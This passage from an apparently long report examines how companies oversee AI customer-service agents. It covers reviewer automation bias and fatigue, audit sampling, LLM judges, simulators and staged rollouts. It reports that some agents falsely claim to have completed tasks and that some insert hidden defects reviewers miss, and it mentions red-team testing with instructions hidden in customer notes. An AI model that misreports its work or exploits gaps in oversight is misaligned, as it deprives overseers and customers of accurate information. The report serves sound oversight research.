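A mismatch does not prove the suggestion was wrong, because the customer may have raised a different problem later. An employee who followed a wrong diagnosis might have recorded it as correct, which would hide the error. Ni and colleagues conclude that employees used the suggestions selectively, and don't blame overreliance for the decline in service quality among the highest-rated staff. They may be right, but a difference of three or four points suggests six seconds is too short to check a diagnosis carefully.

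The assistant raised customer ratings slightly but had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The retailer should therefore not treat high customer ratings as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

### Do experts do better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and were paid to finish quickly. Beck and colleagues' error rates may therefore not apply to trained staff, although the radiologists' results show that experience offers only partial protection.

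Reviewers also see harder cases than average, because a good guardrail escalates the ones it can't decide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People answered 28.4% correctly without help, while the model alone answered 37.7% correctly. Seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's score to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve significantly on those it had answered wrong.

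These participants were also online workers, and some of the questions covered difficult science. A clerk who has handled returns for five years has knowledge that the agent lacks. But the result is a reason not to send difficult replies to temporary staff who know only what they see on the screen.

Reviewers may also not realize they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects, because they ran general checks that could not reveal them. They readily noticed faulty work when a test visibly failed. A flag that identifies the suspect claim, such as "no document supports this guarantee", might give a refund reviewer a similar cue.

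### Can too much review make an agent less safe?

If reviewing uses up attention, each harmless reply a reviewer reads leaves her less able to catch the next bad one. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026 by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models this problem for coding agents.

Turan labelled 125 proposed actions, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server, and chose many difficult cases. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous. A guard then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the others went to a reviewer.

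With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. This is partly because Turan made releasing an action that should have been blocked 50 times as costly as escalating a safe one. He then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who gets tired. If ℓ is the number of actions she has reviewed so far, the probability that she catches a dangerous one is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

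where *C* is her capacity and *r*<sub>min</sub> is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. She catches 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can now get through because the guard releases it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

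| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 80 of the 125 actions works better than escalating all of them. The guard releases some dangerous actions unread, but the reviewer is less tired when she reads the others.

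### How much does the model prove?

The model shows only that more review could reduce safety. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and he describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption. The curve doesn't include rest breaks, so a reviewer never recovers. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is hard to believe given the experiments above.

The order of the reviews also affects how many dangerous actions get through. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the 125 reviews, the formula predicts that about 52% of them would have got through at a capacity of 25. The published figure is 57%, which suggests that more of them came late, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

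At the retailer, six employees share 446 flags a day, or about 74 each. If the same curve applied to each shift and the bad replies were spread evenly, they would approve about 29 of the 90 bad replies with a capacity of 25, and none with a capacity of 75. The result depends almost entirely on capacity, which nobody has measured for refund reviewers.

Turan also examined whether three language models, instructed to act as cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers, agreed on what is risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, usually described as moderate agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. The pragmatic model labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which partly reflects their instructions. Because the reviewers were not human, the result is weak evidence of how much human reviewers disagree.

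Coding actions also differ from refund replies. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a refund should be £40 can check the order record, but they may have more trouble agreeing whether a vague sentence amounts to a promise.

A human study would need to place known errors at random points in real shifts and record the share that reviewers catch early and late. It should vary the number of flags separately from the time available for each, because a reviewer who has read 70 flags may be tired, rushed or both. It should also measure recovery after breaks, wrongly rejected replies, and agreement between people who judge the same replies independently. The researchers would need about 60 independent errors early in shifts and 60 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%.

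### Do load limits and seeded errors help?

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload, which is sensible if attention declines with use. The direct evidence for a limit is thin, because the recommendation does not come from a trial. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts followed wrong advice, but it made their errors more severe, an effect that counting mistakes alone would miss.

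Time per case is also a poor measure of review quality. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A sudden drop in review time may still be a sign that a reviewer has stopped reading.

Reducing false flags may help more than adding reviewers. If the retailer halved its false-block rate to 1.8% without missing more bad replies, each employee would read about 45 flags instead of 74. Under Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, they would approve about 8 bad replies instead of 29.

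The review load can also change when the company replaces its model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one and 29.6% from the other. At 10,000 replies a day, that difference would be 960 reviews, or 48 hours of work at three minutes each.

A company can measure what its reviewers catch by seeding the approval queue with known-bad outputs, as Reid and colleagues suggest. It can write these outputs itself or reuse old cases for which someone with enough time has established the right answer. Twenty a day would take the retailer's reviewers about an hour. The harness must stop any seeded reply they approve from reaching a customer.

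A catch rate of 80% measured on 100 seeded errors has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. One employee may have seen only 17 of those errors, which widens the margin to about 19 points, so the retailer should be careful about judging individuals. The mix of errors also matters, because a test made only of wrong digits could show a high catch rate while reviewers miss most rule violations.

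Seeded errors may not make people more alert. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start, but this did not meaningfully affect how well they judged the next seven. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it", but nobody knows how long such an effect lasts. Seeded errors are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure alertness than as a way to improve it.

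Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to review the rest. For example, each employee could answer a few customers every day without a draft from the agent.

### Would a second opinion catch more?

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because the same persuasive draft can mislead them both. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have seen the same AI suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work.

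Reviewing a random tenth of the flags twice would take a little over two hours a day. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and for a few cases she should work only from the customer's message and the order record, without seeing the draft. The retailer could use disagreements between the reviewers to find unclear rules and mistaken rejections. Finding mistaken rejections matters if the retailer later uses its reviewers' decisions as evidence for lighter checks.

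### Should reviewers have to explain themselves?

Asking reviewers for a reason may make them think, but it can also make rejecting more work than approving. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants rejected fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

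This would be a bad tradeoff for a refund desk, where a false promise does more harm than a needless correction. The retailer could ask reviewers for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections, such as the policy line that supports the promise. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the output and another correct it.

The wording of the request matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people think about an AI's plan before they accepted its writing. People overlooked errors least often when the prompts were about the plan's assumptions and most often when they were "what if" prompts. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the study is weak support for any particular question.

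If giving a reason took an extra 30 seconds per flag, three reviewers would have 3.7 more hours of work a day between them and would be busy 72% of the time instead of 62%. Customers would wait longer, so the retailer might require reasons only for large refunds and unusual promises.

### Does it help to show the evidence first?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approving an agent's work takes more working memory than current interfaces are designed to support. Showing each claim with its source should reduce that burden.

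*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers who had the assistant's citations were 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster. They rejected fewer valid items or accepted fewer invalid ones, and there was no sign that they missed more of what they were looking for.

The retailer could also show reviewers the evidence before the draft, though the support for this is less direct. The pathology experts, cadets and members of the public all answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. No group in those experiments saw the advice first, so the order may not be the reason. The retailer could easily test this by hiding the draft for a random half of its seeded errors until the reviewer has written down the refund she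 would give.

Bonuses look less promising. Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra 75p if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but a larger one would not help a reviewer who does not know the rule.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

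High-risk systems include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not qualify, but a bank's agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness probably would.

The duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

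Awareness alone may not change much. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were not checking the AI's work and carried on anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets more demanding conditions for oversight, including training with cases the trainer knows to be wrong. It also says that overruling the system should not hurt the careers of employees whose managers measure how many cases they finish. At the refund desk, an employee who spends ten minutes stopping a false promise should therefore not look worse on the weekly report than one who approved it in six seconds.

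## How can a company find the errors its checks missed?

The retailer's reviewers can find 90 bad replies a day in the queue, but not the other 10, which the guardrail released without a flag. If the guardrail had missed 90 instead of 10, the queue would look almost the same, but the miss rate would be 50% instead of 10%. To estimate the miss rate, the retailer has to examine replies that the guardrail passed.

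### What do complaints leave out?

Complaints and refund reversals cost little to collect, but they arrive late. If an agent wrongly promises a customer that she can return a used coffee machine, she may wait four weeks before she tries. A clerk learns of the promise only then, and by that time the agent may have promised the same thing to many others.

Complaints are also an incomplete record of errors. A customer who is refunded £400 for a £40 kettle has little reason to complain, and one who is wrongly refused a refund may believe the agent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, where daily estimates of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

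Customers also can't report an error they can't yet see, such as a false statement that the shop has sent a refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counts such false claims of success in 9,876 simulated conversations from τ²-bench. False claims made up 44% to 52% of failures where only the agent controlled the records, but 3% where the simulated customer could check the result.

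The retailer can find this kind of error without waiting for complaints. Every night, ordinary code can compare each message that reports a refund with the payment log. The retailer can't check a two-year guarantee against any log, though, so someone still has to read some of the replies.

### How many replies must an audit read?

In a random audit, an employee rereads released replies chosen by chance. The guardrail releases 9,554 replies a day, 10 of them bad, so an audit of 500 should find

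$$500 \times \frac{10}{9{,}554} \approx 0.52$$

errors, or about one every two days. On 58% of days it will find none. At three minutes per reply it takes 25 hours, which is more than the whole review queue takes.

If *E* is the estimated number of bad replies among those released and *C* is the number the guardrail caught, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{E}{E + C}$$

If an audit finds no errors, *E* is zero, but the retailer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of released replies are bad, which could mean up to 57 bad replies and a miss rate of up to 39%. If the same audit finds one error, *E* rises to 19 and the estimated miss rate to 18%. A manager who reads the daily figure will therefore see a miss rate of zero on most days and a much higher one on the rest.

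Combining the audits from 19 days would give about 10 errors. The 95% range for *E* would then be roughly 5 to 18 a day, which corresponds to a miss rate between 5% and 17%. This is useful, but it takes 475 hours of reading and assumes nothing changed in those 19 days. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 80%, as we assumed for reviewers, the estimate of *E* will be a fifth too low.

### How does risk-weighted sampling work?

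The retailer can find more errors with the same effort if it audits a larger share of the risky replies. Suppose 1,000 of the released replies are risky, because they combine several policies or because the guardrail nearly stopped them, and these contain 8 of the 10 errors. If the retailer audits 250 of them and 250 of the other 8,554, it should find about two errors a day, instead of the half an error it would find by auditing 500 replies at random.

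It then has to weight the results back. Each audited risky reply represents 1,000/250, or 4, released replies, and each of the others represents 8,554/250, or about 34. If the auditors find two errors among the risky replies and none elsewhere, the estimate is 2 × 4, or 8 bad replies. Without the weights, two errors in 500 would suggest 38. In general,

$$E = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if audited reply *i* is bad and 0 otherwise, and π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the audit selected it. Every released reply needs some chance of selection, or the audit can never find errors in the replies that everyone thought were safe.

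It is tempting to spend nearly the whole audit on risky replies, but finding more errors does not always improve the estimate:

| Audit of 500 replies | Errors found per day, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | ±13 |
| 250 risky, 250 others | 2.1 | ±10 |
| 400 risky, 100 others | 3.2 | ±13 |

The last audit finds six times as many errors as the random one, but its estimate is no more precise. Each of the 100 other replies represents 86 replies, so one error among them would raise the estimate by 86. This audit is the best of the three if the retailer mainly wants examples to correct, but to measure the miss rate, the retailer should divide its reviews more evenly.

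Dobi and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation. Sampling in proportion to a risk score narrowed the uncertainty by 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations rose to 20% of the sample, but the uncertainty was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. In live use at Pinterest, sampling with the ordinary score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In the simulation, an outdated risk score made the estimates less precise but did not bias them, because the weights still corrected for how the sample was drawn.

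A poor risk score can make an audit worse than a random one. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, two Amazon researchers, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), found this with 50 labels on a breast-cancer data set. Dividing the cases into groups and then weighting by risk within each group made the audit 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On images of handwritten digits, the same combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels, but on another set of digits it did worse than risk weighting alone. The retailer should expect some improvement, but it can't know how much until it has labelled some of its own replies.

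### Can a language model read everything else?

A language-model judge is a model that grades finished outputs against written criteria. Unlike a guardrail, which runs before the customer replies, a judge can run overnight, so the retailer can use a larger model and include the customer's next message. A message such as "But you just said I could return it" is a useful clue that the agent may have made an error.

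Suppose a judge reads all 9,554 released replies and flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and 1% of the good ones, about 103 replies in total. An employee can read the flagged replies in about five hours and find eight errors, which is 15 times as many as the random audit finds, in a fifth of the time.

The number of flags is a terrible estimate of the number of errors, however, because 95 of the 103 are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's raw score with error rates measured on examples that people have labelled. If *p* is the share of replies the judge flags, *r* the share of bad replies it catches and *f* the share of good replies it flags, the corrected error rate is

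$$e = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

With *p* at 1.08%, *r* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the formula correctly gives *e* as about 0.1%, or 10 bad replies. But if the retailer had measured *f* as 0.9%, the estimate would be 22 bad replies, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled good replies.

The correction works better for common failures, such as replies that are too long, than for rare ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points, which is too wide to measure the 0.1% error rate the retailer is looking for. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at this rate, if a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the items it flags will be acceptable. For rare errors, it is better to have a person read the flagged items.

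Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal what the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of live agents that carry out transactions, argues that a company should correct its reported quality for the judge's miss rate, not just publish both figures. The retailer could test the judge on the 90 bad replies that the guardrail caught, but those may be easier to catch. If the judge catches 80% of them but only 4 of the 10 that the guardrail missed, the retailer would divide 4 by 0.8 and conclude that the guardrail misses five bad replies a day, half the real number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about test examples that differ from the cases a judge will later grade. The random part of the audit should therefore continue, since it is the only part that doesn't depend on a model to find errors.

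A judge may also lack part of the record. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compares a model's labels for Alibaba's customer-service chats with human labels and finds that missing screenshots and employee replies biased the model's. At the refund desk, the judge needs the photograph of the cracked kettle and the tool calls as well as the chat text.

Even a complete conversation may not be enough to reveal the errors that checks missed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that, for the same amount of human review, detectors trained to find false claims of success found 4 to 8 times as many of them as the best judge did.

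### Do more judges help?

A retailer might hope that a panel of judges would find what one judge misses. This depends on whether they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges built from five small open models choose the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same evidence as *n* correlated ones is roughly

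$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges.

Stronger models were more accurate, but their judgments were also more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91% to 93% of cases on one test, but all three were wrong on the same case 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

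*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models from the same developer tend to share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. None of these studies tested false promises to customers, but they are a good reason not to use the guardrail's own model as the judge. They also mean that approval from three automatic judges is much less reassuring than approval from three independent people.

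### How did Nubank build its judges?

The most detailed published account of judges for a customer-service agent comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers who ask where their new bank card is. The agent looks up the customer's profile and the delivery record, asks about the address if something has gone wrong, and can send another card.

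The team began by labelling examples of its work on five criteria. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures marked each example as a pass or a failure and explained why. The majority decided the label. This is more careful than relying on one reader, and at Pinterest a majority vote of three professional reviewers scored about three points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

Each judge was a copy of GPT-4.1-mini with a written prompt for one criterion. The researchers used 70% of the examples to improve the prompts with an automatic method called GEPA. In each round, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, studied the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations, then proposed a new wording. The remaining 30% of the examples provided the final test:

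| Criterion | Labelled examples | Accuracy if every case gets the commoner label | Accuracy with the first prompt | Accuracy with the improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the customer's address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The researchers report no accuracy for the remaining criterion, whether the agent resolved the problem completely.

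The address judge's first prompt had about 12 lines and instructed it to fail an agent that had not collected a full address. The judge therefore failed conversations in which nobody needed a new card, and others in which the customer had confirmed the address on file. The improved prompt has about 80 lines and requires the judge to establish whether the customer needs a new card, whether the bank will post one and whether the address has changed before grading. A retailer that asks a judge "did the agent follow the returns policy?" should expect similar errors.

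The address judge scored 89% on only about 27 test cases. That is 24 right answers, three more than a judge would get by giving every case the same label. The published margin of error is zero because five runs gave the same result, but that measures only the judge's consistency. With so few cases, its real accuracy could plausibly be between about 72% and 96%.

Accuracy also doesn't show the miss rate. About six of the 27 cases have the less common label, though the paper does not specify whether those six are the failures. If they are, the judge's 24 right answers could mean that it caught every failure and raised three false alarms, or that it missed half of the failures and raised no false alarms.

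The researchers then gave the judge prompts to seven models and measured how well the models agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On card reissues, agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 with the first prompt to 0.745 with the improved one, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950.

This agreement shows that the improved prompts leave less room for interpretation, and Gupta and colleagues take it as evidence that the prompts are robust. But models that follow the same mistaken instruction will also agree with each other, so agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right. On the same criterion, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still differed from the analysts' in 18% of test cases.

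### Do the judges' scores predict what customers think?

Nubank compared successive versions of the card agent, which it released gradually. For each version, the researchers plotted the change in the average failure rate, as measured by the judges, against the change in a customer score. The score is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the bank when asked just after a support chat.

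Versions with fewer failures got higher customer scores. Compared with the original, the two best versions lowered the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer score by 37 points. A version that barely improved on the judges' criteria also had little effect on the customer score. This is useful evidence that the judges measure something customers notice. However, it comes from only eleven versions, and the team had already used the judges' scores to discard unpromising ones.

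The size of the improvement is harder to predict. Customer satisfaction with Nubank's debt-management agent rose by 40 points, while the agent's failures fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Satisfaction with its credit-limit agent rose by 4.5 points, although two of that agent's failure rates fell by 15 and 11 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the agents had different criteria and starting points, but a company should not assume that a given drop in failures will produce a given rise in satisfaction.

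Customer scores are also of little use for finding rare false promises. If the agent falsely promises a customer £400 for a used coffee machine, she will probably be pleased until she tries to return it.

### Which part of the system failed?

Knowing that a reply was wrong does not tell the retailer what to repair. A trace helps, because it records every step behind an output, including the documents the agent found, the rules that applied and the final decision. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* uses traces in this way for a customer-service agent on a financial platform. If the refund agent wrongly told a customer to keep her faulty kettle, the trace might show any of these:

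| What the trace contains | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No document about faulty appliances | The document is missing, or the search failed | Write the document or improve the search |
| The right document, but far down the list | The ranking | Retrain the ranking model on this case |
| A rule for unwanted goods, applied to faulty ones | The rule's conditions | Correct the conditions |
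| The right document and rule, but a different answer | The agent's decision | Change the prompt, or train the model on the corrected answer |

Without the trace, a company may blame the language model for a search or ranking error and waste money on a larger model. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the search placed the right help article among its top 50 results for 97% of 309 customer questions, but the ranking model put it first for only 56%. The language model then chose the right article in 81% of cases, and replacing it with GPT-4o changed this by less than one percentage point.

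The researchers therefore retrained the ranking model, which raised the share of conversations with no errors from 86.5% to 88.5% in a separate set of 200. When they kept the old ranking model and instead trained the language model on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions, the share rose to 90.5%. Making both changes raised it to 92.5%. These gains over the original system amount to only 4, 8 and 12 conversations, and the researchers do not claim they are statistically significant.

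Reviewers also checked 1,508 conversations from the agent after launch and the same number from the older system. They judged 89.5% of the agent's conversations correct, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so some of the difference may come from the questions they asked.

Traces in this system go into review queues and sets of old conversations. A person approves each correction to a rule, prompt or help article, and the team replays the old conversations to see whether the correction breaks anything that used to work. This is slower than letting traces change the system automatically, but a system that rewrote its own rules could turn one mistaken complaint into a wrong answer for every customer.

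When the agent hands a conversation to an employee, the employee sees the articles the agent considered and marks the right one, which becomes training material. This collects labels efficiently, but like the review queue, it can miss confident wrong answers because the agent may never hand over those conversations. A company therefore also needs to trace the errors that its random audits find.

### What if the error rate changes?

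An estimate of the miss rate describes the weeks when the retailer collected the data. Later, customers start asking about a new product, the returns period changes, or a developer updates the model behind the agent, the guardrail or the judge. Such changes are called drift.

A small audit detects drift slowly. If the number of bad replies released each day doubled from 10 to 20, a random audit of 500 replies a day would need about two weeks to detect the increase reliably. Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next, but it uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy.

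The judge can also change while the agent stays the same. Dobi and colleagues compared several models as judges on the same policy. The share of violations they caught ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. Switching from one of these models to another could therefore raise a company's measured error rate even if the agent's replies got no worse.

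To tell these cases apart, the retailer can keep a fixed set of replies that people have labelled and have the judge grade it regularly. If the judge's verdicts on this set change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while the live error rate rises, the cause is probably the agent, the policy or the questions. When the returns period falls from 30 days to 14, some of the old labels become wrong, so the retailer needs to record which version of the policy each label was based on. When staff at Pinterest see a sudden rise, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

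A new model may need new instructions even if it is better. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in its card agent, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it replied. GPT-4.1 had inferred this step from context, but GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction. Once Nubank added one, GPT-5 had lower failure rates on every criterion except conciseness. Nubank sensibly reruns its full set of tests before any change of model.

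### Testing with difficult customers

Audits can find only the errors that real customers have already triggered, so the retailer should also have people, or language models playing customers, try to cause errors. Some of these testers should be hostile, for example by claiming to be a manager or hiding instructions in a returns note. Others should just be unusual, for example by changing their story halfway through, writing in two languages, or asking about three orders at once.

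An advantage of these tests over live traffic is that the retailer can write down the right outcome beforehand. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which tests agents with simulated users, a judge given such notes agreed closely with human raters (kappa of 0.84 to 0.92), although the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh and Purwar, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on telecom and retail calls, and recommends keeping human evaluators for criteria that depend more on context.

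The failure rate in these tests does not estimate the live miss rate, because the retailer deliberately chose difficult customers. An agent that fails 20 of 100 hostile conversations could give one bad reply a year or fifty a day, depending on how many hostile customers it serves. The retailer should repair each failure and add the conversation to its fixed set, so that the next change of model or policy does not bring the error back unnoticed.

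## When can the checks be relaxed?

The retailer pays for 48 staff hours a day, including breaks, training and absence, to keep three reviewers on duty for 12 hours. This costs about £1,150 a day. The checks also make customers wait, so the retailer will want to drop some of them as soon as it safely can. But if employees correct an agent's mistakes before customers see them, the company doesn't learn what would have happened without the corrections. To find out, companies give a new agent more freedom in stages.

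### What can each stage reveal?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, describes a typical rollout that starts with offline tests and simulation, then moves to shadow mode, a limited live release and finally a full release. A customer-service agent can also run for a time in copilot mode, where it proposes messages or actions and an employee accepts or corrects them.

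| Stage | Who answers real customers | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Mistakes over a whole conversation, including wrong tool calls | How often real customers cause those mistakes |
| Shadow mode | An employee | What the agent would have written to real customers | How those customers would have responded |
| Copilot mode | An employee, using the agent's drafts | Which drafts employees accept, and how they correct the rest | Errors that employees overlook, and what the agent does without them |
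| Small share of live traffic | The agent | Customers' reactions, complaints and repeat contacts | Rare errors, unless the trial is long |
| Selective automation | The agent when it is confident, otherwise an employee | Results and costs at full scale | Confident errors, unless someone audits them |

Shadow mode is best for judging one reply at a time. In this mode, the refund agent can look up orders but must not pay refunds, so it never receives a payment confirmation and nobody sees what it would have done next. The real conversation also soon departs from the one the agent would have had. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the cracked kettle and the clerk does not, the customer never sends one.

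A live trial on a small share of traffic is often called a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a version in which a company randomly assigns users to the current software or the new release, and blocks the release if it performs significantly worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses and, for features that influence what users do, limited releases with stopping criteria chosen in advance.

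The retailer can move each action to the next stage separately. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a live trial may be enough for an agent that only summarises text, while one that changes records may need shadow mode or human approval. The refund agent could explain delivery times on its own while employees still approve its refunds.

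### Can simulated customers predict real results?

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank tests new versions of its card agents with a simulator called Snowglobe. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and style of writing. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator generates a plausible fake result, so the agent can order replacement cards without the bank posting any. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes.

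To see whether the simulator was realistic, the researchers compared four versions of the card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. Language-model judges graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version on five criteria:

| Version | Average failure rate with real customers | Average failure rate with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
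| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the other two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation of 0.74 high, but with only four versions, a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six.

The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. A real customer may write only "kettle broken", so a simulation in which everyone explains the fault in full could miss mistakes an agent makes when it has too little information. The simulator also invents tool results, so it can't show whether a real payment system would pay twice after a timeout.

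Simulation still lets a team reject bad candidates with little effort. It helped Nubank find failed tool calls and try 29 configurations of the card-management agent in more than 16,000 conversations. Nubank then tested the most promising changes on real customers. Compared with the older card-delivery agent, the new card-management agent raised the customer score by 36.7 points and the self-service rate (the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person) by 4.9 percentage points. Nubank later replaced the agent's language model, which raised the self-service rate by another 8.8 percentage points and cut P95 latency by 25%, without a significant change in the customer score.

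These results don't show how much simulation contributed, because the new agent also handled more kinds of request than the old one. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

The published results of these live tests also don't include rare serious errors. A false promise could even raise both measures, because a pleased customer has no reason to ask for a human agent. The customer scores came from about 2,000 responses in the first test and 2,300 in the second. If one customer in 1,000 suffered a serious error, each sample would include only about two such customers, and their answers would hardly change the average.

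### What does a 1% rollout protect against?

Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. Gupta and colleagues report that each variant of its card-delivery agent started at 1%, and that the company generally watches the self-service rate, customer score, escalations and errors during a rollout.

At the retailer, 1% of traffic is 100 replies a day, of which about one would be bad. The small volume limits the damage if a version is unexpectedly poor, and it lets an employee read every reply, which takes five hours.

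However, a week without serious errors at 1% of traffic is weak evidence. If the agent made one serious error per 1,000 replies, the retailer would have about a 50% chance of seeing none in that week's 700 replies. At full traffic, the same agent would make ten serious errors a day.

### How did T-Tech reduce human approval?

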